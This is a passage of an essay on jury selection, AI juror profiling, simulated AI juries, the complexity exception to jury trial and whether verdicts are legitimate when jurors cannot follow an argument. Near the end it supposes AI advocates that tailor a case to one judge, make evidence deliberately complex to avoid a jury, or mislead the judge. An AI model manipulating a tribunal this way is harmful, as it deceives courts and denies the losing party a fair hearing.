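Early tests found that jurors' verdicts were hard to predict. In an experiment published in 1980, 367 real jurors listened to four recorded mock trials. Their attitudes and personal characteristics together explained only 5% to 16% of the variation in the verdicts they preferred. Estimates for demographics alone go as low as 2%. *Is Attorney-Conducted Voir Dire an Effective Procedure* (Hastie, 1991) reviewed tests of lawyers' judgement and found that lawyers were poor at recognising unfavourable jurors and disagreed about what to look for. Statistical methods did only slightly better. *Scientific Jury Selection* (Diamond, 1990) credited jury consultants with modest success, while a later review, *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*, found the research too flawed to support a clear conclusion.

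The percentages of variation sound smaller than they are. If jurors divide evenly between the two sides, and so do the predictions, then:

share of correct predictions = 0.5 + (√(share of variation explained) ÷ 2)

A model that explains 5% of the variation in verdicts predicts about 61% of them correctly, and one that explains 16% predicts 70% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions about new jurors would be somewhat less accurate, because the researchers fitted their model to the same people whose verdicts it was explaining.

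The evidence still matters more than who is on the jury. Lehmann and Smith (2013), in *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, and Attorney Preferences*, studied felony trials in the four places where Eisenberg and colleagues had compared judges with juries. Juries with higher average incomes acquitted on fewer counts. But every juror's income would have to be about 40% higher to match the effect of a typical difference (one standard deviation) in the strength of the evidence.

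Lawyers on both sides correctly expected richer jurors to favour the prosecution. Defence lawyers also preferred juries with more women. Lehmann and Smith consider this a mistake because women leaned slightly towards the prosecution before deliberating. That criticism seems a little harsh, since juries with more women were, if anything, slightly more lenient in the end.

The best recent comparison of consultants with software is more favourable to both. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 410 online mock jurors complete a questionnaire and decide a case about an allegedly wrongful dismissal. Three consultants read the questionnaires and predicted which side each person would favour. On 137 jurors set aside for testing, the consultants' majority opinion was right 69.3% of the time, while a random forest, a standard method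 that combines many decision trees, was right 81.8% of the time. Always predicting a verdict for the employee would have been right about 57% of the time.

Only the software had learned from the verdicts of 273 other jurors in the same case, although Murthy and colleagues describe it and the consultants as having identical information. A lawyer would have to pay for a large mock trial to get such data. The experiment also left out jurors who favoured neither side, who are presumably the hardest to predict, and it involved no deliberation. It therefore shows that a model trained on jurors' verdicts in a case can beat an expert's intuition about that case, but not that one could do so in an unfamiliar trial.

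### What ten points of accuracy are worth

A small improvement in predicting individual jurors can have a large effect when all twelve must agree. Suppose a prosecutor has a strong case, but 10% of local people would refuse to convict whatever the other jurors said. If the court seats twelve people at random, the chance of a jury with no holdouts is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

A method that correctly classifies 70% of holdouts and 70% of other people would, in a pool of 1,000, identify 70 of the 100 holdouts and mistake 270 of the 900 others for holdouts. If the prosecutor removes everyone it identifies as a holdout, 30 holdouts remain among 660 people, or 4.5%, and the chance that a jury has none rises to 57%.

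| Accuracy of the method | Holdouts among those left | Chance of a jury with no holdout | Average number of people removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 10% | 28% | 0 |
| 60% | 6.9% | 42% | 9 |
| 70% | 4.5% | 57% | 6 |
| 80% | 2.7% | 72% | 4 |

Each 10-percentage-point gain in accuracy raises the chance of a jury with no holdout by about 15 points. A more accurate method also uses fewer challenges, because it strikes fewer people who would have convicted anyway.

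These figures exaggerate what a prosecutor could achieve, because real holdouts often give in, other jurors do not all vote to convict, and a rare type of person is harder to recognise than someone who leans one way in an evenly divided case. But a prosecutor who could recognise in advance the single juror North had warned Parliament about could remove him. An equally accurate method would not help the defence much here, because the defence could not remove the nine in ten people who would convict.

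The two sides' choices are more likely to cancel out when the panel is evenly divided. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009), a study of 277 civil trials by Diamond and her colleagues, found that each side's peremptory challenges were related to jurors' race but had no overall effect on the make-up of the jury when both sides' challenges were combined.

A party with a misleading case may gain most by removing people who would understand it. In the bakery case, an electrical engineer on the panel could explain the meter readings to the other jurors, and the filmed Arizona juries benefited from their best-informed members in this way. In the mock robbery trial, people who were good at science thought guilt more likely, so the defence would also have had reason to remove them. Removing one such person might hardly change the jury's initial leanings but could make it much worse at evaluating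 the advocates.

### What AI adds to the research

AI makes research on jurors cheaper. Murthy and colleagues note that a full consulting service can cost tens of thousands of dollars, more than most public defenders can pay. A language model could read the public posts of a hundred prospective jurors overnight and summarise what the jurors seem to believe about the police or large companies.

Cheaper research could reduce the advantage of rich litigants, but an AI may mistake one person for another with the same name, or take a joke seriously. A lawyer who uses a peremptory challenge to remove someone because of such an error will probably never discover it. There is little evidence that public posts predict verdicts. The software in the wrongful dismissal experiment relied mainly on direct questions about fairness at work, discrimination and responsibility, which few people answer on social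 media.

### Simulated juries

Lawyers can also use AI to rehearse a case before simulated jurors. In Bloomberg Government's *How Litigators Can Use AI to Boost Preparation for Jury Trials* (2025), two litigators suggest testing how different jury pools might react to particular arguments or terms, though they do not expect this to replace mock trials before real people. If the simulation is accurate, an advocate could try hundreds of openings and use the one that persuades the most simulated jurors.

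The University of North Carolina held a public mock trial with AI jurors on 24 October 2025. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acquitted a Black teenager of robbery, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). The case was fictional but based on a real one in which the judge had convicted the defendant. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the event, had been the defense lawyer in the real case. Law students argued both sides, and the models received the testimony as text. All three decided that the prosecution had not proved that the teenager shared the robber's intent and was not merely present.

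The acquittal may have been right, but no human jury heard the same trial, so the event cannot show whether AI jurors resemble human ones. A student who watched was impressed by how much the models remembered (*From Brainstorming to Juror?*, 2025). But the models kept returning to the difference between presence and participation and seemed to ignore whether the defendant knew the others involved. A lawyer who rehearsed a case this way would not learn how jurors might reason about that relationship.

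A test in Nashville on 26 March 2026 compared a human jury with simulated juries on the same invented case. The only account, *The Future of Litigation Research* (Reeves and Yeykelis, 2026), comes from the vendor's side, as Yeykelis runs Viewpoints.ai, the company whose software was tested. In the case, a woman fell from a bar's mechanical bull and later broke her leg when a drunk customer's car hit the vehicle she was riding in. The human jurors favoured the bar by 7 to 4. The company created 100 AI jurors and combined them into 10,000 juries, and the most common result was 7 to 5 for the bar.

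Reeves and Yeykelis call this general agreement, but twelve coin tosses would produce that exact 7–5 split almost as often as their simulation did, about 19% of the time compared with 23%. The human jurors would also have awarded a little over $50,000 if forced to, compared with $200,000 for the simulated jury. A company deciding whether to settle would care more about that difference than about a narrow vote.

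Independent research offers only indirect support. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 AI models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The models usually kept the same verdict, most of them roughly 70% to 80% of the time. Wu notes that published research finds similar resistance to change in people, but no human jurors decided these cases. A simulated jury could also change its mind as often as people do, but for different reasons.

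Whether the statements helped depended on the model. On a 15-point scale of how serious a crime the jurors convicted the defendant of, the statements lowered the average by 0.55 points with Gemini 3 Flash but raised it by 0.59 with Qwen3. Verdicts became harsher on average with 15 of the 20 models. A lawyer who tested a defendant's speech on only one model could therefore be misled about whether the defendant should give it.

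A proper test would have vendors predict the verdicts in many cases that human mock juries had already decided, without seeing those verdicts. Consultants already hold suitable data, but Heise and Heise (2026) note in *Jury Consultants and Empirical Social Science* that the consultants' research belongs to their clients, and suggest that clients use their contracts to demand more transparency.

### Arguments tailored to one person

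Profiling jurors would be more useful if it made arguments to them more persuasive. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this on 900 people in short online debates against a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of moving the participant towards its position than a human without them. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

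The 81% figure doesn't show how much tailoring itself helps, because it comes from comparing a well-informed AI with an uninformed human. Experiments that directly compare tailored and untailored AI arguments find much smaller effects. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people in 2024. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. In the much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personalising a conversation added less than one point.

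These small effects make sense if age and politics reveal little about why a person holds a view. Tailoring might work better if the advocate knew the person's actual reasons, as the AI did in Costello and colleagues' conversations about conspiracy theories. Jurors rarely reveal their reasons before they deliberate. An advocate also has to make one speech to all twelve jurors, and a remark that appeals to one may annoy another. Finding the argument that works best on the whole jury seems a more practical use of AI.

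### Batson and AI rankings

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from removing jurors because of their race. Later decisions extended the rule to defence lawyers, civil cases and gender. A lawyer who suspects discrimination must first give the judge reason to infer it. The other lawyer then offers a neutral explanation, and the judge decides whether it is genuine.

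The procedure is weak because almost any explanation can sound neutral, and a judge who rejects one is in effect calling the lawyer a liar. Diamond and Hans describe an experiment in which practising lawyers, acting as prosecutors, had to remove one of two jurors. One of the two was a journalist who had written about police misconduct. The lawyers removed him 79% of the time when his photograph showed a Black man and 43% when it showed a white man, and they rarely mentioned race. *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives* (2025) describes racial discrimination in jury selection as seemingly intractable, despite the ban.

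An AI ranking would give lawyers another neutral explanation for a challenge, and they might sincerely believe it. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 517, issued in 2025, lawyers may not make discriminatory challenges even when a client, consultant or program recommends them (ABA Journal, *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*). Blazejewski (2025) adds that lawyers must investigate enough to gain "a general understanding of the methodology" behind a ranking.

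A general understanding of a jury-selection program may not be enough to detect discrimination. According to Spahn, lawyers are still allowed to remove jurors because of their age, marital status, disability or socioeconomic status, and a program could use income as an indirect measure of race. Murthy and colleagues found that adding race and gender did not make their software more accurate, so a lawyer could leave them out without losing accuracy. But they did not check whether the software rejected more people of one race. A court could require that check before allowing a lawyer to use such a program.

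### Looking up jurors

The Association's Formal Opinion 466, from 2014, allows lawyers to read what jurors have posted publicly but not to contact them, for example by sending a friend request. The opinion dates from when a person had to do the reading, and it does not limit what a lawyer may infer from those posts.

Some judges have gone further. Before a 2016 copyright trial between Oracle and Google, Judge William Alsup asked the companies to either give up internet research on jurors or tell the panel how they would conduct it, and they gave it up. He was concerned, among other things, that lawyers would use the research to make personal appeals. If a juror's favourite book was *To Kill a Mockingbird*, for example, a lawyer might build an argument about copyright around that novel.

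Diamond and Hans mention that courts can also keep jurors anonymous or release their names only when the trial begins. Late release gave more protection when researching jurors took days, but an AI could now do much of that research during a lunch break. Abolishing peremptory challenges, as Arizona has done, gives lawyers fewer ways to act on a juror's profile, but they can still use it to choose their arguments.

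## The argument for removing complex cases from juries

Lawyers can influence who sits on a jury, but they can't guarantee that the jurors will follow the case. Some judges and law reformers have therefore proposed giving the hardest cases to judges. American courts argued most intensely around 1980 about the complexity exception, a rule that would let a judge alone try a civil case too complex for a jury, despite the right to jury trial. The UK Parliament is now considering a similar rule for fraud trials in England and Wales.

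### The Seventh Amendment and a footnote

The Seventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, adopted in 1791, covers civil cases in federal courts and says that in "suits at common law" the right to a jury "shall be preserved". Because of the word "preserved", judges decide who is entitled to a jury by looking at English practice in 1791. England then had two main kinds of civil court. Juries decided claims for damages in the common law courts. In the Court of Chancery, the chancellor sat without a jury and applied separate rules called equity, which offered remedies such as injunctions when the common law had no adequate one. Federal courts merged the two systems in 1938 but still ask which kind of court would have decided an issue in 1791.

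This historical test seems to make a case's complexity irrelevant. The Supreme Court provided a basis for considering it in *Ross v. Bernhard* (1970), where shareholders sued an investment company's directors on the company's behalf. Courts of equity had traditionally heard such suits, but the Court held that the shareholders could have a jury on any issue for which the company could have had one. Footnote 10 listed three factors for deciding whether an issue is "legal", and so one for a jury: the custom before law and equity merged, the remedy sought, and "the practical abilities and limitations of juries". The Court neither explained nor applied the third. *The Right to Trial by Jury in Complex Civil Litigation*, which calls a complexity exception "unfounded and unwise", notes the irony that *Ross* itself expanded the right to a jury.

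Between 1976 and 1978, four federal trial courts relied on the footnote to refuse jury trials. The first was the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *In Re Boise Cascade Securities Litigation* (1976), a dispute over a company's accounts. In another of the four cases, an antitrust suit against IBM, the jury was deadlocked for 19 days after a five-month trial. The judge asked the foreman whether a jury should hear such a case. The foreman said yes, if the court could find one that was "both a computer technician, a lawyer, an economist".

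### The Ninth Circuit refuses an exception

U.S. Financial, a property company, collapsed in 1973, and investors brought about twenty lawsuits over its accounts. The trial judge estimated that whoever decided them would have to read 100,000 pages during a two-year trial. He reasoned that equity takes over when the common law offers no adequate remedy, and that a trial before people who can't understand the case is not one. A sufficiently complex case therefore belonged to equity, so he refused a jury.

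The Ninth Circuit reversed him by two votes to one in *In re U. S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979). The investors wanted damages for fraud and negligence, claims that common law juries had always decided, and complicated accounts did not change that. The majority doubted that the Supreme Court would make such a radical change to a constitutional test in a footnote to *Ross*. The Court had considered the amendment in depth at least five times since 1970 without mentioning jurors' abilities.

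The parties who wanted a judge also argued that a jury trial would violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because jurors who could not understand the evidence could not reach a rational verdict. The majority assumed that litigants have a right to a competent tribunal, but held that a jury is competent even in complex cases. It reasoned that cases look hopeless at an early stage, but that skilled lawyers have organised the facts into "a coherent theory" by the time of trial. They would have to do the same for a judge, who usually knows no more about computers or economics than a juror does. The judge could also hold separate trials on separate issues, admit summaries of long documents, and appoint a master, a specialist who studies the accounts and reports to the jury.

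Finally, the majority did not think anyone could draw a workable line between cases too complex for a jury and the rest. Tax disputes and plane crashes can be as technical as securities fraud, so a court that made an exception for one would find it hard to refuse the others.

The Ninth Circuit admitted that there was little research on what jurors understand, so its confidence in them rested mostly on principle. Later studies gave that confidence some support by finding that judges and juries agree about as often in moderately complex cases as in simple ones, but those studies included very few trials of this size. One of the court's remedies has also become harder to use, because federal rules since 2003 have largely prevented masters from reporting on jury questions unless the parties consent.

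### What chancellors did with complex cases

If English chancellors had taken cases from juries for being too complex, the historical test itself would support an exception. In a 1980 study prepared at IBM's request, Patrick Devlin, a retired English judge, argued that a chancellor in 1791 had this power, even if he rarely needed it. Supporters of this view could cite *Clench v. Tomley*, a 1603 Chancery case in which the court thought itself better able to judge than "a jury of ploughmen".

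The legal historian Morris Arnold replied the same year that the old cases did not show this. Chancellors had other reasons to take complicated disputes. For example, only they could make a party disclose documents or account for money held for someone else. They often sent disputed questions of fact to a common law jury. A sentence about ploughmen in a short law report may describe one chancellor's attitude without giving the legal ground for his decision.

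Judge Edward Becker of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania had already taken an intermediate view in *Zenith Radio Corp. v. Matsushita Elec. Indus. Co* (1979). He found that complexity could bring a common law dispute into equity, but only in a suit for an accounting and only if the plaintiff chose equity. He also found little evidence that equity took these cases because of doubts about jurors' competence. Becker's reading seems the safest, because Devlin had to infer a general power from a few unusual cases.

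English courts called special juries of merchants for commercial disputes, which also counts against Devlin's argument. In one version, an officer listed 48 suitable people, each side struck out 12, and the jury came from the remaining 24. Eighteenth-century lawyers could therefore deal with difficult evidence by changing who sat on the jury, without taking the case away from it. But a merchant who understood marine insurance might not have coped with 100,000 pages of accounts.

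Parliament abolished most special juries in 1949, but Delaware still allows judges to order one in a complex civil case. A special jury for the bakery case might include electricians and fire engineers, who could challenge a doubtful assumption that neither advocate mentioned. But they would be less representative of the public and might share their professions' mistakes about burn marks.

### The Third Circuit allows one

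Becker's case became the leading authority on the other side. Two American television manufacturers accused a group of Japanese companies of conspiring for decades to drive them out of business with artificially low prices. The parties expected the trial to last a year. Becker ruled that the plaintiffs could have a jury, and the defendants appealed.

Like the Ninth Circuit, the Third Circuit in *In re Japanese Electronic Products* (1980) was not persuaded that history supported an exception and did not think footnote 10 had created a new rule. But it disagreed about due process. It reasoned that fair procedure exists largely to reduce the risk of wrong decisions, and that a jury that cannot understand the evidence or the law does not reduce that risk. The right to a jury could therefore conflict with the right to a rational decision, and the court had to decide which should prevail.

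The court gave a rational decision priority over a jury trial. It reasoned that a trial without a jury is not in itself unfair, since judges decide equity cases alone, but that a verdict from jurors who do not understand the case denies the parties basic justice. A trial judge could therefore refuse a jury, but only in exceptional cases, after considering the size of the case, the difficulty of its concepts, and whether the judge could divide it into manageable parts.

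The Third Circuit also explained why a judge might succeed where jurors failed. Judges can hear a year-long trial as part of their job, and they have experience of litigation. They can question experts, reread the record and reopen the evidence, and they must give written reasons that an appeals court can check. These advantages come more from the job than from intelligence, so they are more convincing than a claim that judges are more intelligent than jurors.

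Nobody found out whether a jury could have understood this case, because Becker later ruled for the defendants without a trial. The Supreme Court largely supported him in 1986, and the case then ended.

### Patent claims and the law today

The Supreme Court came closest to considering jurors' abilities in *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996). Herbert Markman had patented a system for tracking clothes through a dry cleaner's. A jury found that a competitor had infringed the patent, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because he read "inventory" in the patent to mean clothes, and the competitor's system tracked only receipts and money. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the judge or the jury should interpret a patent's claims, the passages that define what the inventor owns.

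The Court unanimously chose the judge. Patents in 1791 did not contain claims of the modern kind, so the Court could not settle the question from history. It therefore relied on skill, concluding that judges interpret documents more often and better than jurors "unburdened by training in exegesis". A patent would also be more likely to mean the same thing in every trial if judges interpreted it.

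*Markman* is a weak precedent for a general complexity exception. The Court compared judges' and juries' ability to read legal documents, not to understand machinery, and did so only after finding that history did not settle who should interpret patents. Once the judge has said what the patent means, juries still decide whether a product infringes it, which is often the more technical question.

The Supreme Court has never adopted the complexity exception or resolved the two appeals courts' disagreement. In 1989 it suggested that the third item in footnote 10 concerned a different problem, whether Congress may send certain disputes to an agency or specialised court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it compared the claim and the penalty with those of the old common law courts, and held that a fund manager accused of securities fraud was entitled to a jury when the government sought a financial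 penalty. The Third Circuit's decision remains binding in the federal courts of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but judges have hardly ever used it. In practice, an American judge who thinks a civil jury will not follow a case must simplify it or get the parties' consent to do without a jury.

### Fraud trials in England

English civil juries had mostly disappeared by the time of the American debate. The Ninth Circuit attributed this to a shortage of men in the First World War and a need to save money in the Depression. English law still gives a right to a civil jury in some cases, but with an explicit exception for complexity. A judge may refuse a jury if the case needs a long examination of documents or a scientific investigation that would be inconvenient with one.

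McDonald's benefited from this rule in the 1990s, when it sued two environmental campaigners, Helen Steel and David Morris, over a leaflet. They wanted a jury, but the courts held that the evidence on diet and disease was too complicated for one. A judge heard the case alone for 313 days and decided most of it for McDonald's. Steel and Morris had mostly represented themselves against an experienced libel barrister, and in 2005 the European Court of Human Rights held that denying them legal aid had made the trial unfair. Removing the jury may have helped the court evaluate the scientific evidence, but it did not reduce the inequality between the advocates.

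Criminal juries have been harder to remove. In 1986 a committee under Lord Roskill recommended that a judge and two lay members with financial expertise should try complex frauds. The committee relied heavily on the opinions of judges and lawyers, because the law on contempt of court prevented anyone from asking jurors how they had reached their verdicts. Walter Merricks, the only dissenting member, objected that nobody had shown that juries were failing. The government did not adopt the recommendation.

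The Criminal Justice Act 2003 would have let a judge try a serious fraud case without a jury if its length or complexity would overburden jurors. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve this provision before it took effect, and they never did. The House of Lords blocked a separate bill in 2007, and Parliament repealed the provision in 2012.

Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts revived the idea in 2025. According to JUSTICE, a legal reform charity that opposes restricting juries, he recommended judge-only trials for some serious and complex cases, such as complex fraud, and trials by a judge and two magistrates for offences likely to bring a sentence of three years or less. The government's bill would have let a judge try most of those lesser cases alone.

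Andy Burnham's government dropped a broader plan to curb jury trials in October 2026 but kept judge-only trials for some fraud and financial offences (Lithgow, 2026, *Controversial plan to curb jury trials scrapped*). The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) says the remaining measure will spare jurors "the personal and financial burdens" of trials that last for months. It does not argue that jurors misunderstand fraud. Belton (2026), in *Will removing juries speed up fraud trials?*, also sets aside whether judges understand financial evidence better, and treats the effect on delays as more important.

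The measure's reach would depend partly on its drafting. In April, the opposition's Kieran Mullan tried to limit it to trials in which every charge is on a list of eligible offences (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 4*, 2026). The government's wording required only one listed charge, so a defendant might lose a jury on an ordinary charge that the prosecution had joined to a fraud charge. The bill passed the Commons on 13 October and reached its report stage in the Lords on 1 December (UK Parliament, *Courts and Tribunals Bill*, 2026), but it had not become law by early December.

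### Whether the argument extends to AI advocates

The American judges worried about financial accounts, economics and long trials, not about the lawyers. The Ninth Circuit treated skilled lawyers as the main reason a jury could cope, and on that view an AI advocate should make juries more capable. It could turn 100,000 pages into a summary that jurors can follow, probably better than any human lawyer could. But each side's summary would still leave out whatever hurt its client.

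The Third Circuit's exception would not apply to an AI that presents familiar points more persuasively. Jurors misled by a vivid, simple story about the bakery's compressor would still have a reasonable understanding of the evidence and the law, which is all the court required.

The manufacturer's reconstruction of the fire, with its thousands of linked calculations, fits the exception much better. But a party can now make its case complex on purpose. If the manufacturer expects a local jury to sympathise with a baker, its AI can produce a reconstruction that no layperson could follow, and its lawyers can then argue that due process requires a judge. A court that accepted this argument would let one party choose the tribunal. The court could reasonably require that the dispute itself be too complex, not just one side's argument, but the two are hard to separate when the best evidence of what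 happened is a long calculation.

Removing a case from a jury helps only if the judge would evaluate it better. Judges who screened expert evidence missed some of the same flaws mock jurors missed, so a judge's training is not much protection. The working conditions the Third Circuit described are more promising, because a judge with the transcript and several months can review an AI's claims one by one, which jurors cannot do in a jury room.

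Written reasons are a less reliable safeguard. American judges often ask each side to draft proposed findings of fact, and some adopt the winner's draft almost word for word. The Supreme Court criticised this practice in 1985 but still deferred to findings made that way. If an AI writes the draft, its best arguments could become the judge's official reasons, and an appeals court would see a thorough, well-organised decision.

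A single judge is also easier to target than a jury, because an AI could tailor its whole case to one person whose views are well documented instead of twelve people it knows little about.

### The case for keeping juries

The strongest English evidence comes from a corruption trial over contracts to extend London's Jubilee line, which collapsed in 2005 after 21 months. Because the jury never deliberated, the psychologist Sally Lloyd-Bostock could interview the jurors about the evidence. She concluded that they had understood the case well and were frustrated mainly by delays and wasted time. Interviews are a weaker check than a test with right answers, because people can believe they understand a case when they do not. Still, the trial seems to have failed for reasons other than the jury's ability to cope, although critics cited it as proof that juries cannot.

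Juries also bring together more kinds of knowledge than one judge has. Even if jurors were no more likely than federal judges to have majored in science or technology (about 7%), a jury of twelve would include at least one such person about 60% of the time. For a jury of six, the smallest that federal civil courts allow, the figure is about 37%. But the other jurors would have to recognise that this person was worth listening to, and a party with a weak technical case would try to remove that person during jury selection.

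After a jury's verdict, a judge can still order a new trial if the verdict goes against the weight of the evidence, or overturn it if no reasonable jury could have reached it. The Ninth Circuit relied on these powers to prevent irrational verdicts. These powers would protect a party from a confused jury, but not from an AI that had also misled the judge.

Juries also give advocates a reason to explain their arguments clearly. The Ninth Circuit cited a judge's suggestion that lawyers may present complex cases better to a jury than to a judge. If the refrigerator manufacturer knows that laypeople will decide, its AI has to look for a way to show them that the fire began in the wall, perhaps with the electricity readings or a physical test. The AI has less reason to do so if the manufacturer can avoid a jury by making the argument harder to follow.

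## Whether a verdict is legitimate if the tribunal cannot follow the winning argument

An advocate who has to persuade laypeople will simplify an argument where possible, but some sound arguments cannot be simplified. Suppose old wiring did start the bakery fire, and every step of the manufacturer's long reconstruction is correct. The jurors find for the manufacturer because the reconstruction impressed them, although none of them could follow it. The verdict is right, but the bakery's owner could still object that nobody properly considered the other side of the case. The public could object that the court imposed a result that nobody in the room could vouch for, and a juror could object to having to decide something without knowing whether it was true.

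### Grounds for trusting an expert

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer made the best-known argument against such verdicts in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). Like Learned Hand, he asked how a layperson could choose between experts who disagree, and he found problems with each method. Looking for logical mistakes rarely settles the matter, because both experts can be coherent. Credentials don't help if both experts have good ones, and it takes some expertise to know which credentials matter. Demeanour is a worse guide still, and according to Goldman's *Experts* (2001), Brewer thought it especially untrustworthy where people pay well for a convincing manner, as litigants do.

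Brewer concluded that jurors who choose by these methods choose arbitrarily, even when they happen to be right. He argued that courts owe litigants "intellectual due process", which *No Need to Toss a Coin* describes as the principle that a decision with no basis in knowledge has no legal justification. Brewer thought the person with legal authority to decide would need scientific training to meet this standard.

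Goldman replies that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons can still have good grounds for thinking them better than an opponent's. He lists five kinds of evidence: how the experts' arguments fare against each other, whether other experts agree, the experts' credentials and specialists' assessments of them, whether an expert has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before. If one expert rebuts everything the other offers and gets no rebuttal in return, a listener who cannot check the rebuttals may still infer that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, but warns that a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

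The debate experiments count against the strongest version of Brewer's claim. People who heard two AI advocates abandoned wrong answers much more readily than right ones, which would not happen if they were choosing arbitrarily. But those advocates were evenly matched. A superhuman advocate facing a human would have a rebuttal for everything whether or not its client was right, so winning the exchange would mainly show which side had the AI. Levy (2024) makes the same objection about people in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, where he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

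Agreement among experts can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so agreement among a thousand of them is no better evidence than the word of one. AI systems could have the same problem. Suppose a court asks five of them to check the reconstruction, and each would approve a flawed one 10% of the time. All five will approve a flawed reconstruction once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes. Levy points out that it takes expertise to tell how independent the members of a field are. In his view, people can use tests like Goldman's only to extend trust they already have to new sources, so the tests don't help people who have no idea whom to trust.

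Track records are more promising because jurors can sometimes check them directly. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which a layperson cannot check, from exoteric ones, which a layperson can check at the time or later. The manufacturer could use its program to predict where scorch marks will appear in a replica of the kitchen, then burn the replica. Jurors who understand none of the calculations could see whether the marks match the prediction. But as with any test record, the prediction has to resemble the question that decides the case.

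Brewer therefore seems right about jurors who are merely impressed by an advocate's performance, but too pessimistic about jurors who rely on a test the advocate could not rig.

### Education or deference

In *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller asked whether an expert should teach jurors enough to reason about the evidence, or whether jurors should defer to the expert's conclusion. They preferred teaching, which is how trials treat most other evidence. In *The Conceptual Challenge of Expert Evidence* (2013), Allen went further and argued that a court cannot plausibly meet the normal aims of a trial if the parties cannot teach the matter to the people deciding the case.

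His reason is that rights depend on facts. If someone takes your phone and claims to own it, your right to the phone is worth little until you can prove it is yours, perhaps with a receipt or the messages on it. Jurors who cannot understand the evidence cannot reliably establish the facts, so they cannot protect the right.

But the same reasoning can support deference. If accurate fact-finding makes rights worth having, the manufacturer loses something important when a court ignores a correct reconstruction and makes it pay for a fire it did not cause. Refusing to hear the dispute would also favor one side, because the owner would then bear the loss. Jurors also defer more than Allen's example suggests, as when they accept a printed receipt without knowing how the till works.

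*Science, Intersubjective Validity, and Judicial Legitimacy* suggests that criticism of how judges and jurors handle science may be overblown, given what courts are for. In an ordinary injury case, the court has to decide which party gives the better account of what happened. The bakery jurors likewise need only choose between the refrigerator and the wiring, but they still need a sound way to compare the two accounts.

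Cheng, in *The Consensus Rule*, proposes that jurors decide, for example, whether the scientific community believes a drug causes a disease, which is easier than deciding whether it does. Jurors would then defer openly, and to a whole field rather than to whichever expert a party hired. The rule would be less useful in the bakery case, because no scientific community has an opinion about where that fire began, though scientists might agree about the program's general method. If an AI had discovered a better method that scientists had not yet assessed, the rule would exclude a sound argument, which may be worth accepting to keep out unsound ones that look just as good.

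### What the loser is owed

Lon Fuller's *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) explains why the owner might have a fair complaint about a correct verdict. Fuller thought adjudication differs from voting or bargaining because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments, and that anything that makes their participation meaningless undermines the process. He favoured written reasons because, without them, the parties have to take it on faith that the judge understood and considered their arguments.

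Suppose the owner's lawyer proves that the kitchen door was open, when the reconstruction assumes it was shut. If the jurors don't know whether the door matters to the calculations, the proof cannot influence them as it should, and the owner has had a hearing in form only. Beecher-Monas similarly argues that judges deprive litigants of intellectual due process when they screen scientific evidence by rules of convenience and ignore the science. The Third Circuit's ruling that a jury must be able to decide rationally protects much the same interest.

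On a strict reading of Fuller, nearly all jury verdicts would be illegitimate, since juries give no reasons. It seems more sensible to ask whether the owner had a real chance to change the result. Jurors can understand an argument about whether the door was open, or about how often the program has been wrong, without following the calculations. They would need a reliable explanation of how each point affects the conclusion. With that, they could defer to the program on the calculations and still give the owner a meaningful hearing.

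### What makes losers accept a decision

Research finds that litigants care a great deal about how a court treats them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents and spoke to about half of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts in between, views of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on how fair the procedure had seemed than on how favourable the result had been.

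Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993), in *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, studied federal arbitration programmes in which either party could reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial. Litigants who thought the procedure fair were more likely to accept the award. But people who like a result may remember the procedure as fairer, and surveys cannot fully separate the two effects.

People in one experiment valued a hearing even when it could not change the outcome. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports the experiment, in which researchers set students a work target. Some students gave their opinion before the researchers fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than did those who had no say.

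Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a tribunal understood the case. The owner might go home satisfied after a courteous hearing before jurors who understood none of the arguments. AI could make it easier to satisfy litigants in this way. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, repeats an example from his earlier work with Alicia Solow-Niederman, in which an AI adjudicator discovers that the losing party is a Rolling Stones fan and plays "You Can't Always Get What You Want". This might comfort the loser, but it would distract from whether the decision was right.

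People seem to value explanations they can understand. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that members of the public considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but that a hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap. The participants were assessing imaginary cases, however, rather than cases they had lost themselves.

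### Verdicts the public can accept

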